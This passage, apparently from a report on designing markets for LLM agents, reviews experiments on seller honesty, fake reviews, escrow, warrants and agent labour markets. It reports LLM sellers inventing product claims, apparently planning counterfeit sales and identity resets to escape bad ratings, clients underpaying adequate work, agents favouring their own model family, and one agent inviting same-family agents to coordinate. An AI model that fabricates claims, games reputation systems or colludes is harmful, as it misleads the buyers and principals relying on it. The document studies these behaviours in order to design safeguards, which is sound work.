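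These rates partly reflect how Yang and colleagues created the pressure. In one prompt, they told sellers that their only objective was to be more attractive than competitors. In another, they told sellers to match every attribute a top competitor listed and to "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to include the honesty instruction. The experiment therefore shows that an honesty instruction often fails when the same prompt contains contrary instructions, but not how often a seller with an ordinary sales goal would lie.

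*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that, and used newer models. Its sellers wrote descriptions of real tools that retrieve data from Amazon or Instagram. Their only instruction was to get their tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or rivals. Each seller saw an example of its tool's output, so the researchers could count claims that contradicted that example. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 4.7 such claims per description for the Amazon tools and 3.3 for the Instagram tools. The other four models made at most 0.8.

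When Gemini was the seller, the tools that buyers chose could answer about 30% of the Amazon questions, down from 89% and close to the 28% expected from random choice. When the other four models were sellers, buyers did about as well as before. The market had no reviews, so a tool that answered almost nothing could keep attracting buyers. An open platform can't choose which models its sellers use, so it has to prepare for the worst models.

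Buyers can't solve the problem by reading listings more carefully. Yang and colleagues showed LLM buyers an honest listing and a copy padded with invented features. When the copy had just one invented feature, the most sceptical model chose it 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95% of the time. The buyers weren't necessarily gullible, because they saw only attributes and prices, and the padded product was better on that information.

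### What made sellers stop fabricating

CARP can protect buyers without changing a seller's behaviour, because a liar's rating falls and fewer people buy from it. To find out whether the penalty also made sellers more honest, Yang and colleagues compared four groups over six rounds:

| Group | Penalty | Text added to the seller's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral text |
| C | Yes | Neutral text |
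| D | Yes | Note about lost reputation and sales |

Sellers in D received the note only after their reputation had fallen. The neutral text was a placebo of the same length that contained only a request to review the organisation and wording of the listing. Sellers in B and C received it in the same rounds that the corresponding seller in D received the note.

The placebo alone changed fabrication by at most four percentage points (B compared with A). Adding the penalty barely changed it (C compared with B), although the sellers saw their rating every round and knew that their sales depended on it. Fabrication fell only in D, where it was 57 and 62 points lower than in B for the two models that fabricated most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two.

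The penalty alone therefore barely deterred these sellers. Six rounds may have been too few for them to work out why their sales were falling. Similarly, a penalty without an explanation had no significant effect in Cahyono's code-checking experiment.

The note, which Yang and colleagues call SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction), reports a loss, attributes it to the seller's latest change and includes the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." Every listing started with only true attributes, so a seller that obeyed would usually remove false ones, whether or not it cared about its sales. Obedience could therefore also explain why the note works. Yang and colleagues conclude that it works through self-interest instead, because it never mentions honesty and because sellers who could lie freely never received it.

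The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group received the note without the penalty. Two more groups would help. One would learn only that its rating and sales had fallen, and the other would receive an order to undo its last change but no penalty. If the first group became as honest as D, the reminder of the loss would be enough. If the second did, the order could explain the whole effect.

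The note also had to stay in the prompt. When it appeared only in the round after a fall in reputation, sellers went back to fabricating as soon as their reputation recovered. With a lasting note not to reintroduce the change, fabrication settled at 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

Stating the rule in advance worked less well than the note. In another test, the prompt in every round included a warning that claims a seller can't back up lead to complaints, a lower reputation and far fewer buyers. Fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6–31% with the note. Yang and colleagues think an agent has to suffer a consequence before it changes its conduct, but there are simpler explanations. The note arrived just after a loss and contained instructions on what to do, while a seller given the rule had to decide which claim to drop. The same prompt also included a warning that leaving out an attractive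 attribute that a rival lists would lose buyers.

Yang and colleagues also classified the reasons sellers gave for their changes. With the note, 62–80% linked a fall in their results to one of their own claims and decided to drop that claim, compared with 27–69% with the rule. But sellers had just read in the note that their last change caused the fall, so some may only have been repeating it.

A platform can include such a note in the message that reports a new rating. It shouldn't copy this one exactly, because the latest change may be true and the complaints may be about an older claim. If the complaint form records which claim was false, the message can name that claim instead.

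### When complaints are too noisy

Any band of forgiven complaints leaves a seller some room to lie. Suppose 30% of misled buyers complain, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and τ is 7.5%. If a seller misleads a share f of its buyers, its expected complaint rate is 0.3f + 0.05(1 − f). This rate reaches τ when f is 10%, so the seller can mislead one buyer in ten without a penalty.

If false complaints are more common, the band has to be wider. At a false-complaint rate of 20% and the same relative margin, τ is 30%. A seller who misleads every buyer then avoids a penalty unless more than 30% of them complain.

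The slope can't fix this. Suppose 30% of misled buyers complain about a seller with no reputation. Under the assumption behind λ = 3.6, only 6.5% would complain about a seller with a perfect reputation. That is within the 7.5% band, where the penalty is zero, so the most trusted seller could lie to every buyer and the higher severity would have no effect.

The platform also has to know the rate of false complaints. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only if enough sellers are close to honest. If most sellers pad their listings, many of the complaints against even these sellers may be justified. The platform will then overestimate the rate of false complaints and make the band too wide.

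Yang and colleagues also told LLM sellers about the band and asked them to stay just inside it. The sellers misjudged it and fabricated 47–77% of their added claims. Under CARP, they misled 24–35% of buyers, whereas a perfectly calibrated seller would have misled about 2%. Stronger models would presumably come closer to the calibrated strategy, which would be better for buyers in this setting.

More informative complaints would help most. Human buyers often don't bother to respond, but a platform can require every buyer's agent to answer a specific question, such as whether the program still works after two weeks. This raises the share of misled buyers who report a problem, and a precise question should also reduce mistaken complaints.

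### Fake and purchased reviews

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could tell LLM-written fake product reviews from real ones. A platform therefore can't rely on a review's text to detect fakes and needs evidence that a trade took place.

ERC-8004, an open registry for agents, accepts ratings without proof of a payment or a completed task. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected about 155,000 ratings from the three blockchains where the registry was most active, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without such proof. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new account.

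Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, had accounts whose first funds traced back to the same source as another reviewer's. This doesn't prove fraud, because a company might fund accounts for many genuine users. But when Xiong and colleagues removed these reviewers' ratings, 78% of rated agents on one of the two larger blockchains and 87% on the other had no ratings left.

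Faking a rating cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. The registry also accepted almost any number as a rating, so a single one of about −155,000 could have reduced the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero. Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but not a larger number of ordinary fakes. To raise an average from m to a target T, an operator needs

k = n(T − m)/(100 − T)

perfect ratings, where n is the number of existing ones. An agent with 40 ratings that average 80 needs 40 more to reach 90. On the cheapest blockchain, they would cost about 11 cents in total.

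Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a trade, using a median or trimmed average, and limiting each reviewer's influence. (One reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.) They also want influencing a score to cost more when more business depends on it.

Requiring proof of payment isn't enough to prevent fake reviews, because an operator can buy from its own agent and lose only the transaction fee. A 10% marketplace commission makes this more expensive, since a fake review of a $60 job then costs $6 in commission.

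Ramji and colleagues make fakes expensive without charging a commission. To recommend sellers to a buyer, their system relies on other buyers who pay sellers that buyer already uses, so an operator has to spend money at those sellers to gain influence. Taking first place in the recommendations to all 813 buyers in their test would have cost $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers spent. It would have cost $358 if the system had only counted buyers with a seller in common. Targeted attacks are still cheap: an operator could have reached first place in the recommendations to the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, for $291. Payment records also show only that someone bought, not whether they were satisfied, and a new seller has no rating until one of the buyers the system relies on pays it.

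Generic praise that adds no information about a product can mislead a buyer's agent, even if every reviewer has made a purchase. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) added a sentence of such praise to some reviews of the product that an LLM agent had ranked last. With both models tested, the product moved up the ranking, and it rose further when more reviews contained such a sentence. Generic praise is hard to recognise as manipulation, because only about 20% of the ordinary review text they sampled concerned specific attributes.

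Hou and colleagues reduced the effect with a filter that keeps only claims about specific attributes and merges claims that mean the same thing. A hundred reviews that praise the battery then count as one piece of evidence. The filter doesn't check whether claims are true, and it presumably loses some useful information about how many buyers agree.

Sellers can also make up popularity claims in their own listings. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed LLM shoppers two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one, and raised that product's price until the shoppers chose it only half the time. Among the sentences that won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, the price increase needed to reach that point ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A platform that knows its sales figures should therefore remove sellers' own popularity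 claims and show the real numbers.

### Reviewers who can't judge quality

Honest reviews help only if the reviewer knows whether the product was good. In *Agent Bazaar* by Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), LLM buyers in a simulated used-car market learned each car's true quality after buying it. They then voted on whether the description had been accurate, and a seller's rating was its share of positive votes among the last ten. Honest sellers kept almost perfect ratings, while deceptive sellers' ratings fell to between 40% and 50%.

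Buyers still didn't use this difference consistently. When one operator controlled nine of the twelve sellers, its deceptive listings earned 10–17% of the revenue. In a market with six such sellers, telling buyers to compare the description with the price and the seller's rating reduced the deceptive share by about 30%. The effect of a lower rating also depends on the buyer's model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that all the shopping agents it tested preferred better ratings, but some much more strongly than others. A designer should measure how many sales a seller loses when its rating drops by one star before deciding how severe a penalty has to be.

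On a real platform, nobody tells the reviewer a product's true quality. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) points out that a simulated buyer has no basis for a rating because it never uses the product, so the study had to give each buyer an experience drawn from real customers' reviews. An agent that orders a coat for its principal has the same problem, and a platform that asks it for a rating on delivery may get little more than a summary of the listing.

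LLM reviewers may judge poorly even when they can examine the work. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of scientific papers and reviews, in which reviews written entirely by LLMs gave scores too close together to separate good papers from bad ones. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback written by teaching assistants with feedback written by an LLM. The LLM rater scored the LLM's feedback higher than human raters did, and the assistants' feedback lower. If the same bias affects purchases, human sellers would get worse ratings than LLM sellers for equally good work.

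A platform can reduce the need for judgement by asking reviewers for facts instead of an overall score. A buyer's agent can report whether the code passed its tests, or ask its principal after a month whether the coat kept out the rain. The platform can also give reviewers some work of known quality without telling them which it is. If their ratings don't separate the good work from the bad, the platform shouldn't base penalties on those ratings.

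## Choosing who pays, when, and what is held as security

Bad reviews hurt a seller only by reducing its later sales, so they have little effect on a seller that is about to leave the market or can return under a new name. A settlement rule affects the trade itself, by determining who holds the money when the buyer discovers that the work is bad and whether that side must return any of it.

### Who bears the loss

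In the earlier example of the $60 invoice program, careful work costs the seller $40, while sloppy work costs $10 and is worth only $20 to the shop. The table shows who loses under each of six rules when the seller does sloppy work or the shop would rather not pay.

| Rule | Seller does sloppy work | Shop would rather not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer in advance | Shop loses $40 | Shop has already paid |
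| Purchase funded by the platform | Platform pays $60 for code worth $20 | Shop never pays anyway |
| Payment on delivery | Shop loses $40 unless it notices before paying | Seller keeps the code but has spent $40 on it |
| Payment at the buyer's discretion | Seller loses $10 if the shop pays nothing | Seller loses $40 on careful work |
| Escrow | Shop loses $40 if the judge approves the code; otherwise seller loses $10 | Seller loses $40 only if the judge rejects careful work |
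| Warrant | Seller loses the warrant if the shop challenges and wins | Warrant doesn't help the seller |

Payment at the buyer's discretion has the opposite weakness to payment in advance. Once the shop has the code, it is $60 better off if it pays nothing. A seller that expects this won't start work, and the trade's surplus disappears just as it does when the seller can't be trusted. The rule can work if the shop needs the same sellers again, or if sellers can see how it has paid others. (The next section describes underpayment in an agent market called Diagon.)

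Under escrow, the seller's pay depends on whoever judges the work. With the tests in the earlier example, careful work earned the seller $20 and sloppy work $8. But if the tests also reject one careful job in five, careful work earns an average of 0.8 × $60 − $40 = $8, and the seller has no reason to prefer it. A designer therefore has to measure how often the judge rejects good work as well as how often it accepts bad work. If the shop is the judge, escrow is little better for the seller than payment at the shop's discretion.

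With a warrant, the platform holds a deposit from the seller instead of the buyer, so the seller can't avoid the penalty by leaving the market. But a warrant protects only the buyer, so the platform still needs one of the other rules to make sure the seller gets paid.

### Purchases that cost the buyer nothing

In *House Rules*, purchases rose 2.6-fold when they cost the buyer nothing. Such purchases are no longer evidence that buyers value the goods, which follows from the payment rule alone. Buyers also have no reason to choose the cheaper of two programs, so sellers can raise their prices until the platform stops them.

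Agents can even create income from nothing if the platform credits sellers without charging buyers. Suppose two agents each list a useless program for $60 and buy the other's. Under an ordinary transfer, each would pay $60, receive $60 and lose any fees. Without the charge to buyers, each gains $60. After 100 exchanges, each has gained $6,000, although neither has run the other's program. The agents don't need an agreement, since one can buy from others for free and hope that they buy from it in return. If the platform also scores agents by their balance, those with the most trading partners may outscore those with the best code.

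Charging buyers part of the price solves only part of the problem. If buyers pay $12 of the $60 price, a purchase shows that they expect at least $12 of value, but two agents that buy from each other still gain $48 each. The LLM eBay mechanism has a similar weakness. Honest sellers receive about 1.6 times the price, so two sellers that bought each other's models for $60 would each gain about $36, even if neither had any use for the model it bought.

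The remedy is to ensure that the participants in a trade never receive more in total than they pay. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) applies this principle to referral commissions, which could otherwise tempt a referrer to invent customers. It takes the commission out of the fee on each sale. If the fee is 2% and the commission is half of that, a referrer that sells to itself loses 1% of each sale.

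A platform that still wants free purchases, perhaps to get a new market started, can give each buyer a fixed number of credits that expire and don't count towards the buyer's score. Each purchase then uses a credit that could have bought something else, so it at least shows which products the buyer prefers. Agents can still trade favours, but only until their credits run out. Crediting the seller only after the buyer has used the program would make such favours harder to disguise.

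### A market with warrants

Lei and colleagues tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, the simulated market in which many sellers planned to exploit the delay before ratings appeared. Each market had ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o agents, and lasted ten rounds. Each round, every seller chose how many high- and low-quality goods to make and how to advertise them. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings, and learned the true quality only after buying.

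A high-quality good cost $4 to make and was worth $12 to a buyer, while a low-quality good cost $2 and was worth $4. The platform fixed the price at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low quality. Sellers therefore couldn't compete on price, and lying about quality was the main way to cheat.

In half of the main experiment, sellers could also attach a warrant to a listing, staking $8 on a claim of high quality or $2 on a claim of low quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the stake if the claim was false.

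| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no successful challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high with a warrant, successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

A cheated buyer who challenges ends up only $1 worse off than one who was honestly sold a high-quality good. The warrant therefore compensates the buyer as well as punishing the seller, whereas a fine paid to the platform would only punish the seller.

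### How many lies buyers have to challenge

Let p be the share of warranted lies that buyers challenge. A warranted lie then earns the seller 6 − 8p on average, and an honest high-quality sale earns 4. Honesty pays more if

6 − 8p < 4, so p > 1/4

The price doesn't affect this comparison, because the liar and the honest seller charge the same. To deter lying, the expected loss, p times the stake, must exceed the $2 that the liar saves on production. This is the same condition as for fines in the Cournot market, except that the sanction here is the loss of the stake.

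The threshold of a quarter compares the profit from one dishonest sale with the profit from one honest sale. But sellers in TruthMarketTwin had a production budget of $18 per round, enough for four high-quality goods or nine low-quality ones. Four honest sales earn $16. If buyers challenge exactly a quarter of warranted lies, nine dishonest sales earn 9 × $4 = $36. Assuming that the stakes don't come out of the same budget, buyers have to challenge slightly more than half of the lies before a full round of lying earns less than a full round of honest sales. A designer should therefore compare what a seller can earn by using all its resources honestly with what it can earn by using them to cheat, especially if cheating saves time or computing power that the seller can use for more sales.

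In this market, cheated buyers knew they had been cheated, and a challenge earned them a guaranteed $7 after the fee. If buyers instead couldn't judge quality and had to pay $1 to find out, a challenge would be worthwhile only if more than one warranted claim in eight were false, since 1/8 × $8 = $1. If false claims were rarer, nobody would challenge, and lying would become profitable again. Under the sale-by-sale comparison, the market would settle where one claim in eight is false and buyers challenge a quarter of all claims. That share of false claims equals the challenge fee divided by the stake, so the platform could halve it by halving the fee or doubling the stake.

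Larger stakes are riskier for honest sellers if the judge makes mistakes. In TruthMarketTwin, a challenge could succeed only against a false claim. But if honest sellers wrongly lost an $8 stake on 5% of their high-quality sales, they would earn an average of $3.60 per high-quality sale instead of $4.

The largest gap is that warrants were voluntary, so a seller that lied without one kept the full $6, however many buyers would have challenged it. Lei and colleagues show that warrants can solve this if buyers refuse every claim of high quality that has no warrant. Honest sellers then attach a warrant, because they get the stake back, while liars either lose the stake or find no buyers. But in the experiment, buyers had more than enough money to buy every item on sale, and they did so in every market. A platform that can't count on buyers being more selective should require a warrant for any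 claim of high quality.

### What the sellers did

Lei and colleagues ran five markets with only ratings and five with both ratings and warrants. The table shows the averages per market. A counterfeit is a low-quality good sold as high quality.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality goods sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality goods sold | 95.2 | 83.0 |
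| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With warrants, counterfeits fell from 13% of sales to 3%. Their number varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5 without warrants and 9.4 with them. The drop is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to luck, but five runs are too few to show whether warrants prevent most counterfeits or only some.

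With warrants available, sellers earned $84 from 14 counterfeits, exactly $6 each. Buyers' total gain likewise matches a loss of exactly $4 on each counterfeit. If buyers had won any challenges, sellers would have earned less and buyers would have lost less. So either these counterfeits had no warrant, or buyers never challenged them, or the totals leave out the stakes. The first explanation is the most likely, because counterfeits without a warrant were more profitable. If so, sellers never tested the threshold of a quarter.

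Most of the improvement for buyers also came from extra production. Honest high-quality sales rose by about 149, worth $594 to buyers, while the drop in counterfeits saved them $127. Judging by the goods sold, sellers used 64% of their production budgets without warrants and 92% with them. Buyers purchased everything on offer in both cases, so demand can't explain the increase, although Lei and colleagues suggest that buyers responded to the warrants. Part of the reason for the increase may be that a seller that re-entered the market under a fresh reputation had to give up a round of sales.

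Even without warrants, these sellers were far more honest than profit-maximising sellers would have been. Every item sold, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's income, and the most profitable plan was to sell nine counterfeits in every round. Ten sellers following that plan would have sold 900 counterfeits per market, instead of 45.8. The sellers may not have noticed this, because their prompt included a warning that some goods might not sell and that good ratings might attract buyers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might work out that ratings had no effect on sales. A designer should repeat the test with current models and with too few buyers to buy everything, so that ratings affect sales.

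### Did the interviews suggest the answers?

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in every round of markets with ratings only. Sellers favoured switching to low quality in the last round in all of their answers, and favoured re-entering the market under a new identity to escape bad reviews in 63.4% of them. The questions probably account for much of these figures, which makes them weaker evidence of planned fraud than they seem.

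Each question offered two options, one of which spelled out the exploit. In the question about the start of the market, that option was "Exploit: Sell Low Quality to maximize early capital while buyers are blind." The sellers' prompt gave maximising profit as their sole objective, so this option was the correct answer. The question about re-entry also included the claim, for every seller, that it had many bad reviews because of its own fraud, whether or not that was true. The question about the last round offered selling low quality as the alternative to "remain Honest", although selling low quality is honest if the seller advertises it as such.

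The sellers' conduct didn't match their answers very well. In the markets used to compare ratings with warrants, the ten sellers together sold only about 10–13 low-quality goods in each round after the first, including those advertised honestly. If all ten had spent their last budget on counterfeits, they would have sold 90 in the final round alone. Sellers re-entered the market only about 11 times per run, or roughly once each.

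The interviews could also have changed how sellers behaved. Lei and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the questions and answers out of the agents' memory. Yet ratings-only markets averaged 131.6 counterfeits in the runs reported with the interviews, nearly three times the 45.8 in the runs compared with warrants. This gap is larger than the measured effect of warrants, and the reason for it isn't clear.

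A better interview would first ask an open question, such as what the seller plans to list next and why, before naming any way to cheat. The designer could then compare each answer with the seller's next listing. The designer could also ask the same questions in markets with warrants. If the answers stay the same there, they probably reflect the wording of the questions more than the rule.

### Pressure and communication

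In another test, sellers could message each other, and the researchers started by posting bad news about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment in the sellers' channel.

| News in the sellers' channel | Counterfeits, ratings only | Counterfeits, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

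Warrants nearly eliminated counterfeits in two of these cases but had little effect in the price war, where the difference of 1.8 is well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues think warrants are weakest when pressure squeezes profit margins, but no margins changed in this test because the platform still fixed all prices. The competitors' discounts of 18–25% existed only in the message.

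With a fixed stake, a real price war wouldn't raise the share of lies that buyers must challenge above 25% either, as long as honest high-quality sales stay profitable, because the price cancels out of the calculation. A price war could weaken the warrant if the stake were a percentage of the price. For example, with a price of $4.50 and a stake equal to the price, buyers would have to challenge 44% of lies.

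More surprisingly, counterfeits were rare in all of these markets. Even with ratings only, there were fewer than ten, compared with 45.8 in the main experiment. One explanation is that communication made sellers more honest. The instructions for the channel invited sellers to share their plans, and an agent that has announced an honest plan may stick to it. In theory, though, such announcements shouldn't affect behaviour, because they weren't binding and one seller's profit didn't depend on what the others did.

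The bad news itself could also have made sellers more cautious. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no market had a channel without bad news. Adding a channel with a neutral message would be an inexpensive way to separate them. It also isn't certain that communication differed, since Lei and colleagues say in two places that the main experiment had no communication and in a third that it did.

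### What payment systems provide in late 2026

A platform can base its settlement rule on existing standards or drafts. x402, the standard for paying for online services, suits small immediate payments. Its *Payment Schemes* documentation describes one scheme for fixed prices, one in which the buyer sets a maximum and the seller charges for actual usage, and one that collects many tiny payments. AP2, which Google launched in 2025, deals with permission to buy (*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*). Two drafts deal with escrow. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for job escrow on the Ethereum blockchain, and the Agentic Settlement Protocol (ASP) by Mohammadkhani and colleagues adds rules for delivery and refunds to an existing escrow design.

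| | x402 (fixed price or maximum) | AP2 | ERC-8183 | ASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Agent signs the amount and payee | User signs a purchase or a set of limits | Client pays the budget into escrow | Agent signs the seller's full terms |
| Getting money back | Seller has to send a new payment | Depends on the payment method | Full refund if the evaluator rejects the work or the job expires | Refund by the seller's rules, or after the hold expires |
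| Disputes | No procedure | Signed records serve as evidence | Evaluator's decision is final | Optional arbiter during a challenge period |
| Spending limits | Optional, in the buyer's software | Merchant and payment provider check the user's limits | The job's budget | Limit in the agent's wallet |

With x402, the buyer bears nearly all the risk. According to Coinbase, which developed the standard, fixed-price and maximum-price payments are irreversible once settled, and there are no chargebacks (reversals that card customers can request from their bank). Buyers face a similar risk with the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), whose charge payments reach the seller immediately. According to MPP's *Refunds*, it is up to the seller to send money back.

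Spending limits therefore matter more than they would with a card. Coinbase's software can cap a single payment and the total over a period, and restrict which sellers an agent may pay. It counts a payment towards the total before sending it, and keeps counting it if the outcome is unclear. This helps when an agent creates a new payment instead of checking one that is still pending, which it could easily do and which may make the buyer pay twice.

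AP2 is more precise about what the agent may buy. When the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The user has to give consent through an interface that no language model controls. Ordinary software has to check the signatures and limits, so an agent can't use persuasion to bypass these checks.

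PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority. For example, an agent given $500 for office supplies could spend $400 on a games console. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the bank may not be able to tell, because it sees what the agent spent but not necessarily what the shopper authorised. AP2 records both, but the merchant receives the record of the goods and the bank receives the record of the payment. Version 0.2 has no automatic way for the bank to request the merchant's record in a dispute.

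These records can prove that the agent had permission to buy a coat, but not that the coat keeps out the rain. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, makes this distinction the starting point for a draft dispute procedure between agents. In the April version, Stone proposes a filing fee and an arbitrator who can release the escrow, refund it or split it. As of September, this was still one author's proposal rather than an agreed standard. (The section on testing before launch covers the mediation of disputes.)

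ERC-8183 avoids a separate dispute procedure by letting one evaluator decide alone whether to accept the work once the seller has submitted it. This protects the seller, because the client can't take the money back itself at that point. But the standard lets clients appoint themselves as evaluator, and such a client can keep the work and reject it to get a refund. The client also gets a refund if the evaluator does nothing until the job expires. A seller should therefore check who the evaluator is before starting. A platform could also pay the seller when the evaluator doesn't respond, but a client whose agent crashes would then pay for unchecked work.

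An independent evaluator may also have reasons to be unfair. In the related escrow system that Xiong and colleagues describe, the seller receives the budget minus a platform fee and an evaluator fee. If evaluators earn their fee only on completed jobs, they gain from approving bad work. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one contributor suggests that evaluators put down their own deposit and the system assign them at random. The contributor notes that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption, which is the warrant condition applied to the evaluator.

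Escrow also needs deadlines that fit the seller's business. Suppose a hotel holds a room until 18:00 but the escrow holds the guest's money only until 17:00. If the hotel confirms the room at 17:30, the guest may already have taken the money back. Mohammadkhani and colleagues therefore set a deadline for confirming a purchase, early enough for the payment to go through before the hold ends. If a payment can take ten minutes and the hold ends at 17:00, the seller has to confirm by 16:50. They haven't yet measured how well the design works in practice. They also acknowledge that the buyer has to trust the operator, because the escrow can't return money that the operator releases without delivery. The buyer then has to rely on a refund or a challenge.

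### Matching the rule to the trade

Payment in advance is usually good enough for standardised services that cost a few cents per call. A bad call costs the buyer less than any inspection would, and the main danger is that an agent repeats it thousands of times. At 2 cents per call, 10,000 useless calls cost $200, but a spending cap can limit the loss to $5 a day. OKX AI's settlement rule follows the same logic.

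Escrow suits larger jobs whose quality can be checked soon after delivery. The check should come from a test or a third party, because the buyer and seller each have a stake in the result. If the work has several parts, the platform should allow partial payment. ERC-8183 permits only full payment or a full refund, so a seller that completes nine parts out of ten may get nothing.

If faults appear only later, long escrow would leave the seller waiting for its money. A warrant lets the platform pay the seller at once and hold a deposit until any fault should have appeared. In the invoice example, sloppy work saves the seller $30. If a quarter of sloppy jobs are successfully challenged, the deposit has to exceed $120, twice the price, to deter it. A seller with ten recent jobs would then have more than $1,200 tied up, which a large operator can afford more easily than a newcomer. If three quarters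 of sloppy jobs were successfully challenged, the deposit would only have to exceed $40, so a platform that wants small sellers should first make faults easier to prove.

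## Choosing what agents know about each other and who stays in the market

A platform could ask for a smaller deposit from a seller with a long, good record than from a stranger, but only if identity rules prevent the seller from abandoning that record after cheating someone. These rules also determine what agents find out about each other, and agents can use that information to play favourites or collude.

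### Name, model and principal

People use "identity" to mean a persistent name with a record, the model family behind an agent, or the principal responsible for the agent. These can change separately. A principal can run agents under ten names on one model, or replace the model behind a well-reviewed name.

| What other agents can see | What it makes possible | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
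| Name and record | Buyers can avoid cheats and return to good sellers | Members of a cartel can recognise and punish a seller that undercuts them |
| Model family | Buyers can avoid models with known weaknesses | Agents can favour their own family or coordinate with it |
| Principal | Victims can seek compensation, and a ban can cover all of a principal's agents | Sellers can charge a rich principal more |

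Showing buyers which model family a seller uses could help them judge its claims. In the *Toolflation* experiment, one of five models made far more false claims about its tools than the others, and buyers who knew this could have trusted its listings less. But the label would also have hurt any careful operator who used that model. The platform could instead keep the model family private and check that model's listings more often.

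Agents that can see each other's model family may also try to collude. In *House Rules*, one agent asked others of its own family to coordinate, but none answered. It is easier to measure whether disclosure changes ordinary trade.

### Diagon, a labour market for agents

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) introduces Diagon, a simulated market in which 25 LLM agents from five model families hire one another. Its 234 tasks come from existing tests of AI agents. Of these, 47 are professional tasks, 112 are data queries, and 75 require correctly formatted commands to other software. Each agent has skills in one field, such as coding or finance, so it can gain by hiring agents with other skills. The July 2026 revision of the paper covers ten runs of 24 rounds.

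In each round, every agent receives tasks and, as the client, has to offer them to the others. The others see the task, the reward and how fully the client has paid in the past, and submit sealed bids with a price and a plan. The client picks a winner or rejects all the bids. The winner chooses how strong a model to use for the work and which tools to give it. The client then inspects the result and decides how much to pay, which must be at least half the agreed price. The share it paid is added to both sides' records.

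Trading raised the surplus per task to 1.58 times that of agents working alone. The earlier version's headline result, based on three runs, was that traders ended up with 3.2 times the wealth. Wealth is harder to interpret than surplus because the two groups were paid differently. Agents working alone were paid according to objective test scores, while contractors in the market received at least half of the price even for bad work.

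Clients underpaid 14% of adequate work. They had a motive, since paying half of a $10 price saves $5 and the only penalty is a worse record. But some may have misjudged the work. In the earlier version, clients could tell excellent work from obvious failures, but among work that scored below 50%, payment was only weakly correlated with quality (0.16). A designer could separate the two causes by asking agents to judge work that somebody else pays for. If they rate adequate work as low as paying clients do, greed isn't the main cause of underpayment.

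The guaranteed half payment protects bad contractors as well as good ones. In the $60 invoice example, sloppy work saves the seller $30, the same amount it loses if the shop pays only half. The seller therefore earns $20 from either careful work at full price or sloppy work at half price. If clients pay only half for 14% of careful jobs, careful work earns an average of $15.80, and the seller's only remaining reason to do it is fear of a bad record. At the same rate of underpayment, the guarantee would have to be below about 42% of the price to make careful work more profitable. But a lower guarantee also makes underpaying more tempting, so the rate would probably rise.

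Diagon could tolerate this better than most markets. In the earlier version, the reward for a task was at least five times what a standard model needed to complete it, so a contractor could often make a profit on half pay. A market with thin margins would need someone other than the client to judge the work.

Recording the same payment for both sides also makes an underpaid contractor look worse to later clients. The platform could compare each payment with what the client usually pays. A contractor who receives 70% from a client that pays everyone 70% has probably done nothing wrong.

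Liu and colleagues also told agents to be honest or collaborative, but neither instruction consistently reduced payment disputes. The earlier version of the paper reported that telling agents to be honest increased disputes, because honest judgements of poor work create conflict, but it tested each instruction in only one run. An honest client that can't judge quality will still withhold money from good contractors, so improving inspection is more promising than improving the prompt.

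### What happened when model families were visible

When agents could see each other's model families, trade between families fell sharply, without any gain in quality or wealth. The earlier version reports a fall from 86% to 67% of trades, again in a single run. Each agent had 24 possible partners, 20 of them from other families, so if agents picked partners at random, about 83% of trades would be between families. Agents that couldn't see the family labels therefore traded almost as if families didn't exist. With the labels, the share of trades within families more than doubled, from 14% to 33%.

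This favouritism matters even if it doesn't reduce average wealth. A family has only five agents in this market, so a client that hires only within its own family may find just one specialist in the field it needs. That specialist then has no reason to bid low. An agent from a rare family would have even fewer partners.

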